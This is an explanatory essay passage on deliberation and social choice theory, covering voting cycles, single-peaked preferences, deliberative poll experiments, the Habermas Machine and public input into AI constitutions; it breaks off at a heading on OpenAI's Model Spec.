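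A group could instead ask a committee to draft a workable code and then vote on the whole. This avoids contradictions if the committee does its job, but it lets the drafters decide which compromises people can vote for. The group could also let someone resolve conflicts as they arise, subject to appeal, which List and Pettit compare to the role of a company's directors. In the library, that person would have to decide whether to close in the evenings, leave one person alone on duty, or spend more money. The votes would not help, because each clause passed by the same two-to-one majority.

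## How could deliberation settle what counting votes cannot?

If the library's members had talked before they voted, they could have noticed that their three rules conflicted, told one another how much each rule mattered, and perhaps changed their minds about one.

Deliberative democrats think reasoned discussion can settle questions that voting can't. In the boldest version of this idea, which the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster summed up in 1986, rational discussion would tend to make people's preferences unanimous, so they wouldn't need to vote. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, replies that very few organisations decide by consensus alone. People often cite the Quakers as one that does, but other groups have to vote after their discussions.

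The discussion must then improve the vote. It could discourage preferences that people cannot defend in public, or give voters information that ballots leave out. It could also lead people to agree on what their disagreement is about.

### Preferences that people cannot defend

The regressive transfer takes 10 units from C and splits them between A and B. A can vote for it without giving a reason, but in a discussion, C can ask for one. A could answer, "Because I would have 5 more units," which explains A's vote but gives C no reason to accept the transfer.

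The political theorist John Dryzek, quoted in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012), thinks the whole point of deliberation is that people have to defend their preferences publicly and give up the rankings they can't defend. This would narrow Arrow's unrestricted domain without an organiser refusing to count some ballots.

How well this works depends on what counts as a defence. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* requires reasons that the people who hear them can understand. A's reason easily passes that test, since C understands wanting more units. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen sets a stricter test. In Estlund's account of his view, a justification must use terms that citizens with a wide range of reasonable moral, religious and philosophical views can accept. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas imagines an "ideal speech situation", where everyone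 is fully informed, has unlimited time, and is persuaded only by the force of reasons. A's wish for 5 more units would not persuade C in that situation.

A could offer a more respectable reason, that C has worked too few hours to deserve 25 units. But this argument also counts against A, who would lose 5 units under division by hours. Even if A doesn't believe it, B and C can hold A to what it implies. This is an advantage over a secret ballot. It fits the hope that the political theorist David Miller expresses in *Deliberative democracy and social choice* (1992), that open discussion can lead people to an agreed judgement on policy instead of a sum of their separate wants.

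Deliberation helps less when people disagree sincerely. B can publicly defend dividing by hours, C can defend dividing by household, and each can accept that the other's reason has some weight. Discussion may embarrass A into dropping the regressive transfer, but the group still has to choose between hours and household need.

### Information that ballots leave out

Suppose B supported the regressive transfer without knowing that C is ill. C can't report the illness on a ballot but can mention it in a discussion. If B then changes sides, the transfer fails by two votes to one. Sen found that votes leave out this kind of information, and he looks to public reasoning to supply it.

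Ballots can leave out information even when all the voters want the same thing. List describes a jury problem that Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed in 1998. Twelve jurors must be unanimous to convict. Each has a private piece of evidence that is 70 per cent likely to point the right way, and each wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is above 99 per cent. If they all vote according to their own evidence, they will convict an innocent defendant less than once in a million trials.

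But a juror whose evidence points to innocence can change the verdict only if the other eleven vote to convict. In that case, eleven pieces of evidence point to guilt and one to innocence, and if guilt and innocence seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt is above 99.9 per cent. So the juror should vote to convict, against their own evidence. Every other juror with the same kind of evidence can reason the same way, so the votes no longer reflect what the jurors know.

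The jurors can solve the problem by telling one another what they have seen. They can then convict when at least nine of the twelve pieces of evidence point to guilt, which makes guilt more than 99 per cent likely. If only eight do, the probability is about 97 per cent and they should acquit. They have no reason to lie, because they all want to convict in the same cases. A juror willing to convict at 95 per cent would have a reason to lie. A, B and C are in a much worse position, because every unit one of them gains is lost by the others, so B can't simply take C's word about the illness.

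People may also understate their own troubles, as the widows in Bengal did. So a discussion can miss the person who is worst off even when everybody speaks honestly, and the group might learn more from a doctor's visit than from more discussion.

Some disputes remain even when people have complete information. In *Two Concepts of Agreement*, List (2002) gives the example of people who agree about all the environmental effects of a new industrial development but disagree about whether those effects matter more than the economic benefits.

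Juan Perote-Peña and Ashley Piggins, whose model List reviews, assume that there is a right answer and that one member of the group knows it, and ask when that person can convince the others. In their model, everyone speaks sincerely, and nobody who ranks two options correctly changes that ranking. People can be persuaded only by those whose rankings are close enough to their own. The right answer doesn't spread if they listen only to the people most like them, but it can if they are more tolerant and someone carefully arranges who talks to whom, and in what order, and chooses a suitable voting method for the final decision.

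List has also proved a theorem about discussion that resembles Arrow's theorem about voting. He treats a discussion as a method that turns people's initial rankings of the options into their final rankings. Suppose the method works for any initial rankings, leaves everyone with a consistent ranking, preserves unanimous agreement, and doesn't always make people ignore their own starting views. Suppose also that people's final order of two options depends only on how everybody ordered those two at the start. With more than two options, the only discussion that meets all these conditions is one in which nobody changes their mind.

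List thinks the last condition is probably too strict, because what people say about one option often changes how others see the rest. Relaxing the condition is a sensible solution, but he points out that if my opinion of a third option can affect how you rank the first two, I may be able to gain by misstating that opinion.

### Five households and one line

Discussion might also help people who never agree on an answer. Five households farm neighbouring plots and must decide whether to pool none, half or all of the harvest and share it equally:

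| Household | Ranking before discussion | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | None, half, all | None, half, all |
| Emil | None, half, all | None, half, all |
| Fay | Half, all, none | Half, all, none |
| Gus | Half, all, none | Half, all, none |
| Hana | All, none, half | All, half, none |

Before the discussion, the majority votes form a cycle. "None" beats "half" with the votes of Dora, Emil and Hana, "half" beats "all" by four to one, and "all" beats "none" with the votes of Fay, Gus and Hana.

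The cycle depends on Hana's ranking. She thinks pooling half the harvest would bring all the bookkeeping of a common store without ending the inequality, so she would rather pool nothing than half. The others persuade her that the question is how much they should share, and that the bookkeeping is irrelevant to it. Sharing everything is still her first choice, but she now prefers half to nothing. With that one change, "half" beats "none" by three to two and "all" by four to one, so the cycle is gone.

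After the discussion, the five rankings are single-peaked. This means we can place the options on a line, from none through half to all, so that each household likes options less the further they lie from its favourite in either direction. With three options, the rankings are single-peaked on this line if no household ranks the middle option, half, last.

The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that an odd number of people with such rankings always have a majority winner. The winner is the favourite of the median person, who stands in the middle when people are lined up by their favourite options. Here the favourites are none, none, half, half and all, so the median household wants half. The households whose favourite is "half" or further right are a majority, and they all prefer "half" to anything on its left, because those options are further from what they want. The same argument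 works for anything to the right of "half".

It also rules out cycles. In a cycle, majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, so none of the three beats both of the others. But people's rankings of just these three options would still fit along the line, so by Black's argument one of them would have to beat the other two.

List adds that majority rule gives nobody a reason to vote insincerely on rankings like these. Dora is already on the "none" side of the median, so pretending to hate pooling more than she does wouldn't move it.

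### How discussion might produce the line

The households agreed on which dimension the issue depends on, but not on the answer. List calls this meta-agreement. In *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003), Dryzek and List argue that deliberation can create the conditions under which voting gives meaningful results. They conclude that social choice theory is an argument for deliberation rather than against democracy.

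On List's account, people do this through discussion in three steps. They first identify a single dimension that matters, such as how much of the harvest to share. They then agree on where each option lies along it, so that sharing half falls between sharing none and sharing all. Finally, each person picks a favourite position and ranks the other options by their distance from it. List describes the first step as a question of values, the second as often a question of fact, and the third as a matter of rationality.

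This is a more modest hope than Elster's, since people need only agree on what the question is. It may also be a better way to avoid cycles than making people's rankings more alike. List cites calculations by William Gehrlein in which greater similarity reduced the risk of cycles, but by much less than one might expect. In other studies List cites, consistent majorities were likely even if only 75 per cent of people fitted the line. One exception can still matter in a small group, as with the five households, four of which already fitted before the discussion. Even Riker, who thought voting results largely arbitrary, accepted that a shared dimension would prevent cycles, though he expected one only on minor issues.

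### Was Hana being irrational?

Jonathan Aldred, in a reply to Dryzek and List also titled *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2004), pointed out that people can agree on a dimension and still not have single-peaked rankings. In his examples, as Ottonelli and Porello report them, hair colour is a way of describing people's hair but has no obvious order from left to right. Hair length does have an order, but someone may like very short and very long hair and dislike everything in between.

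Ottonelli and Porello answer that a person like this doesn't really care about length. The person may care about looking young, and if so has not accepted the dimension the others agreed on. We could say the same of Hana, who cared about bookkeeping as well as sharing.

Roy and Abou Zeid (2023), in *Meta-agreement and Rational Single-Peaked Preferences*, challenge this reply with an example. Friends in Munich are choosing between a Japanese restaurant, a Bavarian one, and one that mixes the two. They agree that the only question is how exotic the food should be, and that the mixed restaurant lies in the middle. One of them likes both exotic and conventional food but dislikes them mixed, so she ranks the mixed restaurant last. She has considered exactly the reasons the group agreed were relevant, but weighs their combination differently.

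This seems right. Hana might have dropped her worry about bookkeeping and still thought that half-sharing combines the drawbacks of both systems. Her neighbours could try to change her mind, but they couldn't accuse her of a logical mistake. If rankings do line up after a discussion, it may be because people are willing to compromise.

### How much people must already agree on

Ottonelli and Porello accept that the steps, taken together, produce single-peaked rankings. They object that the steps demand so much agreement that completing them may be harder than agreeing on the answer itself.

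The argument starts from the observation that people rarely defend a proposal as the least fair one available. Those who want to keep their own harvest will appeal to a different value, such as productivity. The two sides can then arrange the options along the same line only if ranking them by productivity exactly reverses their ranking by fairness.

That can easily fail. Suppose everyone agrees that pooling all the harvest is fairest, followed by pooling half, then none. They also agree that pooling none is most productive, followed by all, then half, because keeping two sets of accounts wastes time. A household that cares about fairness ranks the options all, half, none. One that cares about productivity ranks them none, all, half. If a third wants a compromise and ranks them half, none, all, majority voting produces a cycle again, even though all three agree on the facts and agree that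 the issue is fairness against productivity.

People often disagree about the facts as well. Many political arguments are between people who want the same thing but expect different policies to achieve it. People may also use the same word for different things. Ottonelli and Porello give the example of compulsory maternity leave, which some people would support and others would oppose, both in the name of gender equality. To place such policies on one line, the group would first have to decide what equality means, which is much of what they are arguing about.

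People can agree on an answer for different reasons. Some feminists who support abortion rights might back a ban on a particular practice on safety grounds, alongside people who oppose all abortion. List's legislators also had different reasons for agreeing to protect the habitat. Neither group has a meta-agreement or needs one to agree on an answer.

These examples show only that agreement on the answer is sometimes easier to reach than agreement on a common line. On questions like the harvest, where some want to share more and others less, people seem more likely to agree on a common line. Deliberation can also prevent cycles without producing such a line. Sen showed in 1966 that majority decisions are consistent if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. For example, if everyone either loves or hates a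 proposal, so that nobody ranks it second, it can't form a cycle with any two others, even if the rankings fit no single line. List suggests that deliberative democrats have paid less attention to such conditions because it is harder to see how talking would bring them about.

### When discussion adds a dimension

List himself thinks the first step, settling on one dimension, is the hardest. Discussion may even take a group further from it. Suppose A, B and C are arguing only about how far shares should depend on hours worked, and then C mentions the illness. The group is now better informed, but it has to consider need as well as work, and McKelvey proved that with two dimensions there is almost never a proposal that no other can defeat in a majority vote.

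A chairman could restore order by ruling the illness out of the discussion, but this would remove the kind of information the discussion was supposed to supply. The political scientist David van Mill argued that this problem is general. The more freely people can raise new points, the less reason we have to expect their final rankings to fit together, and someone still has to combine those rankings. "Too much participation and we do not get stability", he wrote, while too little leaves the discussion overly constrained.

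David Miller argues that a group that has discussed an issue may be able to choose a voting method that suits it. People might agree to use plurality voting when enthusiasm matters most and the Borda count when they want to avoid a widely disliked result. This is useful as long as they agree on what kind of issue it is. Mackie adds that whether deliberation reduces voting cycles enough is an empirical question, and that other things may reduce them just as well.

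A shared dimension doesn't protect the poorest either. Suppose A, B and C agree that the question is how many of C's 25 units should be taken and split between A and B, and that the options are 0, 10 and 25. If each person just wants more units, A and B rank the options 25, 10, 0, and C ranks them in reverse. These rankings are single-peaked, and the median position is to take all 25 units, which a stable majority supports.

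C's best hope is to object to the question. If the three had instead agreed to ask how far they should reduce inequality, the same options would look very different, and A would have to explain in public why they should increase it. Choosing the dimension is therefore a substantive decision, even though everyone can still disagree about the answer.

### Estlund on the flight from substance

Some deliberative democrats hope to avoid substantive standards. Habermas rejects the idea that reason is an "alien authority" standing outside political discussion. On this view, we should ask only whether a decision came from a democratic procedure and whether it preserves such procedures. This test can condemn some results without a separate theory of justice. For example, if a society votes to take the vote away from women, the decision damages the procedure that produced it.

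Estlund calls this hope a flight from substance and thinks it fails. Habermas counts a decision as legitimate if an ideal discussion *could* have produced it. The discussion A, B and C actually held was not ideal, because C was tired and A talked too much. To apply Habermas's test to the regressive transfer, we have to ask whether fully informed people, moved only by reasons, could have agreed to it, and the answer doesn't depend on what anyone said at the actual meeting. The regressive transfer might fail the test even after a long and fair debate, and the progressive transfer might pass even if somebody had imposed it by decree. So the test is a standard for judging outcomes, and we can apply it without knowing how a decision was made. Estlund compares it to Rawls's principles of justice, which also come from an imagined choice and are not a voting procedure.

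Waldron values discussion for a different reason, one that doesn't depend on any ideal. He thinks a large assembly is fair because it hears many people's opinions, and that hearing people is a form of respect whether or not it leads to wiser laws. Estlund replies by imagining a game in which everyone throws darts at a board that lists the options, and the group adopts the option with the most hits. Each person has an equal opportunity to use their skill, and skilled throwers do better, just as skilled speakers do in a debate. If fairness were all that mattered, we would have no reason to prefer the debate.

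He allows that discussion can be worthwhile even when it doesn't improve the decision. Students on a prom committee may understand their choices better after discussing them, even if the prom turns out no better. But he doubts that this benefit is important enough to justify the way we make laws. Waldron can fairly say that listening to people respects them in a way that handing them a dart does not. Still, it would be odd to show C respect by listening carefully while assuming that nothing C said could improve the decision.

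Cohen's position is harder to attack, because he openly builds substantive requirements into the procedure. Suppose a majority votes, after a fair debate, to restrict a minority's religion. The law has no justification that members of the minority could reasonably accept. In Cohen's view, this excludes them from the people who are supposed to rule themselves, so the law is "a failure of democracy" and not merely an injustice committed by one. Religious liberty is then part of what democratic deliberation means, rather than a limit imposed from outside.

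Estlund objects that this stretches the idea of democracy too far. Hobbes, who was not a democrat, also thought that government must be justifiable to each person it rules. Even if a wise monarch passed only laws that every reasonable subject could accept, the subjects would not be governing themselves. Cohen also describes ideal deliberation as free, meaning that prior norms do not bind the participants, and this is hard to reconcile with a standard that their decisions must meet.

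Cohen and Estlund disagree partly about the word "democracy", since both think a fair debate followed by a fair vote can produce a law that lacks legitimacy, and Estlund doesn't object to substantive standards as such. He wants people who use them to admit it. Cohen does, but much then depends on his standard. When C rejects the regressive transfer because need matters more than hours, the group must know whether a reasonable person left with 15 units could accept the case for hours. If not, the transfer is illegitimate however long they discussed it. Otherwise, C has been given a proper justification and has lost the vote.

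## What have experiments with deliberating groups found?

Dryzek and List expected discussion to prevent majority cycles by aligning people's rankings, and researchers have since looked for this effect in real groups. Others have tested whether groups can agree on the answer itself, such as a rule for distributing money.

### Before and after a deliberative poll

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used data from nine deliberative polls. The organisers of such a poll interview a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue. Those who accept receive a balanced briefing, talk in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the same questions as in the first interview.

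The polls covered thirteen issues, with between 132 and 343 participants each. For each issue, List and colleagues calculated S = m/n, where n is the number of participants and m is the largest number whose rankings all fit along one line. Four of the five farming households fitted a line before their discussion, so their S was 0.8, and it rose to 1 when Hana changed her ranking. S tends to be lower when there are more options, so the most useful comparison is between the same people before and after. These are six of the thirteen issues:

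| Issue | Options | S before | S after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing tax revenue between towns, New Haven | 4 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| How to meet electricity needs, Texas (SWEPCO) | 4 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Goals for electricity supply, Texas (SWEPCO) | 5 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Service at the local airport, New Haven | 3 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Australia's head of state | 3 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| The future of the British monarchy | 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

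On average, S rose by 0.10. It rose on all ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, but the average for the three prominent ones (the airport and the two heads of state) hardly changed.

People might line up in this way just by copying the rankings of politicians they like. To check, List and colleagues divided the participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. S rose by 0.15 on average among the better informed and by 0.05 among the rest. This suggests that learning played a part, although the better informed may already have been more used to political argument.

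The participants did not generally come to agree on the answer. List and colleagues measured agreement by, in effect, the chance that two participants picked at random have the same first choice. This chance rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. In the poll commissioned by SWEPCO, a Texas electricity company, 69 per cent of those with a first choice initially wanted new wind or solar plants. Afterwards the most popular policy was conservation, with only 51 per cent. In Australia, by contrast, support for a president appointed by parliament rose from 21 to 64 per cent of first choices, while S fell. So people can move towards the same answer without lining up along a common dimension, or line up without moving towards the same answer.

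Some of the increase in S in Texas may have come just from people making up their minds, since someone with no clear favourite is hard to place on any line. Only 149 of SWEPCO's 232 participants had a single first choice among the policies before the weekend, and 224 had one afterwards. This effect can't account for the result on tax revenue in New Haven, where 10 more people had a first choice after the weekend but 38 more had rankings that fitted the line.

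Deliberation also didn't end a majority cycle in any of these groups, because on all thirteen issues there was already an option that no other could beat before the discussions began. This supports Mackie's view that cycles are rare. The weekend did change which option that was on eight of the thirteen issues, so it had a much clearer effect on what the majority wanted than on whether the majority was consistent.

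### An experiment in New Haven

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effects of everything else that happened between the two interviews, such as reading the briefing or talking to friends. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, therefore built an experiment into the New Haven poll of March 2002. They randomly assigned eight small groups to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and tax revenue in the afternoon, and eight others to do the reverse. Everyone answered the questionnaire again after the first session. On Sunday all the groups returned to both issues, and everyone answered the questionnaire a last time at the end.

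The values of S for tax revenue were:

| | Before the weekend | After the first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed tax revenue first (68 people) | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Discussed the airport first (64 people) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

Both halves had received the same briefing at home, but most of the increase in each half came only when that half discussed the issue. This is good evidence that the sessions themselves brought people's rankings into line. But each session also included questions to experts, so we can't tell whether talking to fellow citizens had this effect.

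Opinions changed on the same timetable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the people who discussed tax revenue first moved by 0.31 away from local control and towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. The others moved by 0.01 the other way over that period, then by 0.32 towards sharing when they discussed it themselves. In each half of the participants, the option that beat each of the others changed from state incentives to voluntary agreements between towns. Many people changed their first choice, but first choices were about as scattered at the end as at the beginning.

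On the airport, S changed little and the two halves hardly differed. The region's main newspaper had run 74 articles about airport expansion in the previous year but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. Farrar and colleagues suggest that a weekend of deliberation has less effect on issues people have already argued about. This is a reasonable guess, but two issues are too few to establish it. If it is right, deliberation would also have less effect on the most familiar moral disputes. However, List and colleagues point out that many important issues receive little public attention.

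Only 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed came to the weekend, for which they received $200. A third of those who came had been to graduate school, compared with 22 per cent of those who stayed away. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two halves fair, but people with less education or no interest in attending might have responded differently.

### Choosing a rule for pay

Unlike Farrar and colleagues, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) asked their participants to reach an agreement. In *Choosing Justice*, groups of five students were asked to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income before any of them knew what their own income would be. Rawls had argued that people in roughly this position would choose to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. The economist John Harsanyi had expected them to maximise average utility, which the experimenters represented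 by average income.

The students first studied four principles, passed a test on them, and practised on examples such as this one, in thousands of dollars a year:

| Income class | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32 | 28 | 31 | 21 |
| Medium high | 27 | 22 | 24 | 20 |
| Medium | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Medium low | 13 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
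| Low | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Average, if the classes are equally large | 21.6 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 18.2 |

Rawls's principle selects distribution 4, which has the highest minimum. Maximising the average selects distribution 1. The students could also maximise the average while setting a floor that nobody's income may fall below. A floor of $14,000 selects distribution 3. Or they could maximise the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. A limit of $15,000 selects distribution 2.

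In most versions of the experiment, once a group had chosen a principle, the experimenters assigned each student to an income class at random and paid them $1 for every $10,000 of income. The students could propose other principles and talk for as long as they liked. Discussions lasted about 25 minutes on average, and the students voted by secret ballot. If a group failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

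Of the 83 groups that had to agree unanimously, 76 did so. The seven that failed were all in Warsaw, where the organisers mistakenly told groups to vote after five minutes and did not let them resume discussion after a deadlock. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, including some that needed only a majority, about three quarters chose the highest average with a floor, ten chose the highest average alone, and one chose Rawls's principle. A limit on the gap attracted little interest.

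The pattern was similar in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw, although Poland was then under communist rule and the United States under Ronald Reagan. An earlier report on the Canadian and American groups, *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), also found a strong preference for a floor. It tested whether the students' willingness to take risks explained their choices, and found only one weak correlation, of 0.17. Students who were more willing to take risks were slightly more favourable to Rawls's principle, even though it is the most cautious of the four.

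The groups agreed on content and not just on a common dimension, because they decided that nobody should fall below some minimum. One student wanted to be rich but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry." Others worried that a generous minimum would weaken the incentive to work. Setting a minimum but no maximum let the groups accommodate both concerns.

But part of the agreement comes from how flexible the principle is. In the example above, a floor of $12,000 selects distribution 1, just as maximising the average does, while a floor of $15,000 selects distribution 4, just as Rawls's principle does. So two groups can both vote for "a floor" and end up with different distributions. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American sites and $19,700 in Warsaw, and groups at the same site also differed by thousands of dollars. A floor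 of $11,000 would make no difference in the example, but it would matter a good deal in another practice situation, where maximising the average left the lowest class with only $6,000.

The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, compared a floor to fire insurance. People insure their houses to avoid a calamity, which doesn't commit them to making the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. The comparison explains the students' choices well, but it also suggests a selfish reason for them, since a floor protects anyone who might end up poor. The choices are evidence about justice only if we already think that a fair rule is one people would choose without knowing their own position, as Rawls, Harsanyi and the experimenters all do.

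That ignorance came from the experimenters rather than from the discussion. A, B and C know what each of them holds. If they had to choose before finding out, the regressive transfer would lose its appeal, since it lowers the smallest share and leaves the average unchanged. None of the students' four principles favours it. A would probably object, as Nozick might, that the units already belong to somebody, whereas the experimenters' random payments belong to nobody until they assign them.

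### Like-minded groups

Who takes part in a deliberation can matter as much as what they know. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people in Colorado in ten small groups, with liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs. The groups discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and members recorded their opinions privately before and after. The liberal groups generally became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, and opinions within the groups became more alike.

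In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues distinguish homogenization, in which group members' attitudes vary less, from polarization, in which their average attitude moves towards the nearer extreme. Suppose five people rate a treaty 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10. If they all end at 7, they have homogenized but not polarized, because the average is still 7. If they end at 7, 8, 9, 10 and 10, they have polarized, because the average has risen to 8.8, though they still disagree.

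By contrast, Fishkin (2025) argues in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical* that deliberation can reduce polarization. He and the Colorado researchers may both be right, because their groups were very different. Deliberative polls draw a random sample, mix people of different opinions in each small group, and provide moderators, balanced briefings and opposing experts. Members of each Colorado group already leaned the same way, so most of the arguments they heard probably supported what they already thought.

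The Colorado result is a reason not to treat agreement as a sign that a group has found the right rule. If A and B discuss hours worked without C, they may become more confident that C has too many units. Their agreement would then reflect who was in the room more than what C deserves. Including C might change the discussion, but the organisers have to decide before it starts whether to invite C.

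### How persuasion can create a cycle

Mixed groups can have the opposite problem, in which partial persuasion makes the majority's preferences less consistent. Take three of the farming households, with these rankings:

| Household | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | None, half, all | None, half, all |
| Fay | Half, all, none | Half, all, none |
| Hana | All, half, none | All, none, half |

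Before they talk, "half" beats each of the other options by two to one. Dora then persuades Hana that the bookkeeping makes sharing half the worst arrangement. Hana still wants to share everything, but now prefers sharing nothing to sharing half. Her move towards Dora's view on that one pair of options creates a majority cycle, in which "none" beats "half", "half" beats "all", and "all" beats "none".

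Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, studied this kind of change with computer simulations. The simulated people revised their rankings after learning those of others. When they gave enough weight to others' opinions, discussion tended to make the group's preferences more coherent. When they were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create cycles, whether or not they reached a meta-agreement on what the issue was about.

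The simulations show what could happen under stated assumptions about how people change their minds, so they do not contradict the results from New Haven. They suggest that participants' openness matters as well as the information they receive. A deliberative poll may attract unusually open-minded people, since participants have to spend a weekend listening to people who disagree with them.

### The Habermas Machine

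In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported experiments on the Habermas Machine, a system that uses language models to draft statements a group can agree on. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member writes an opinion, and a language model drafts 16 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats this until it has four winning drafts. The members then rank those four themselves, and the same voting rule selects the group's statement.

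Tessler and his colleagues found that after people used the system, their opinions moved towards a common position and their groups became less divided. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The shift in opinions is some evidence that people came to agree on content. Their agreement on a statement is weaker evidence, because people can approve the same sentence while expecting different things from it, as when supporters and opponents of maternity leave all appeal to gender equality.

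The system doesn't avoid the problems of voting, because it must still choose among the drafts. It uses the Schulze method, which compares options in pairs and selects any option that beats all the others. Chooi and colleagues object that this allows a narrow majority to override everyone else. Suppose ten people rank eleven drafts, and six of them rank one draft first, while the other four rank it last. The Schulze method selects that draft. Tessler and his colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average, but this doesn't guarantee that they will do so in a particular group.

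Chooi and colleagues propose a guarantee based on work by the economist Hervé Moulin. A set of people can block a draft if the share of all drafts that they unanimously prefer to it is greater than the share of people outside their set. The four opponents all prefer the other ten of the eleven drafts, or 91 per cent, to the majority's favourite. The other six people are 60 per cent of the group, so the four can block that draft. At least one draft always survives. The ten people can find one by taking one turn each to strike out their least favourite remaining draft, until one is left.

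*Deliberative Machines*, a Waterloo thesis, searches for the statement that leaves the least satisfied participant as satisfied as possible. This applies the maximin idea to wording instead of income. It protects a lone dissenter but may also give one person with extreme views a great deal of influence.

Chooi and colleagues tested their proposal on opinions that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, not on real groups. The Schulze method and plurality voting sometimes selected statements that a sizeable minority would have blocked. Language models asked to directly write a common-ground statement did well unless they were poorly matched to the population.

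Even the power to block depends on the mix of drafts the model produces. Suppose it produces a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and an insult to a minority 1 per cent of the time. Any subgroup larger than 1 per cent of the group can then block the insult if all its members prefer the neutral summaries. But if 99 per cent of the drafts express the majority's view and only 1 per cent express a view the minority prefers, a minority of 40 per cent cannot block the majority's view, because it would need to prefer more than 60 per cent of the drafts. Chooi and colleagues accept that the mix of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters, so somebody has to choose a suitable model first.

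## What happens when the public is asked to set norms for AI systems?

Users of the Habermas Machine vote on statements drafted by a language model whose developer has already trained it to follow norms on matters such as insults and politics. Most developers choose these norms themselves. Anthropic writes them into a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, writes them into its Model Spec. Both companies have asked members of the public what such a document should require.

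### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used public votes to write a constitution for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI from the vote, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

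Participants used a website called Polis, where they could agree, disagree or pass on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed one statement that would have had the AI report illegal activity, reasoning that the model had no way to report anything. That no longer holds for models that can send emails and use other software.

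The researchers then scored each statement on a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by voting pattern, and a statement's score was the share of the first group likely to agree with it multiplied by the share of the second. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. The lowest score among the statements they chose was 0.723.

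This rule can reject a statement that has as much overall support as one it accepts. Suppose the larger of the two groups contains 65 per cent of the participants. If 86 per cent of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.74 and the rule accepts it. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller support another statement, its overall support is also about 86 per cent, but it scores 0.67 and the rule rejects it.

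*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The rule protects minorities more than this description suggests, since a bare majority would not be enough. But it protects only minorities that the software identifies as a group. If a tenth of each group firmly opposes a statement and everyone else supports it, the statement scores 0.81 and passes easily. The rule also violates Arrow's independence condition, because the groups depend on how people voted on all the other statements.

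The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one Anthropic's own. In this kind of training, a model compares answers using the principles in its constitution and learns to give the ones that fit them better.

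About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well on language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

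The public model's answers to political questions matched the opinions of every American political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give opinions more often. The cross-section of Americans who approved its constitution may have wanted this, since someone with firm political views can still want a chatbot to stay out of politics.

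The researchers could not directly measure whether either model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such a model follows any specific principle. Participants also voted on each principle separately, so the model had to resolve any conflicts between them, as the library's staff did when they couldn't follow all three of their rules.

Anthropic had no obligation to adopt the result. The company reported in its 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added one principle from this research, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that the experiment proved public participation feasible, but that companies' own constitutions still lack democratic authority however much thought goes into them. This is a fair objection to a company that claims to speak for the public, but it doesn't show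 that the company's principles are worse than the ones the public would have chosen.

### OpenAI's grants and the Model Spec

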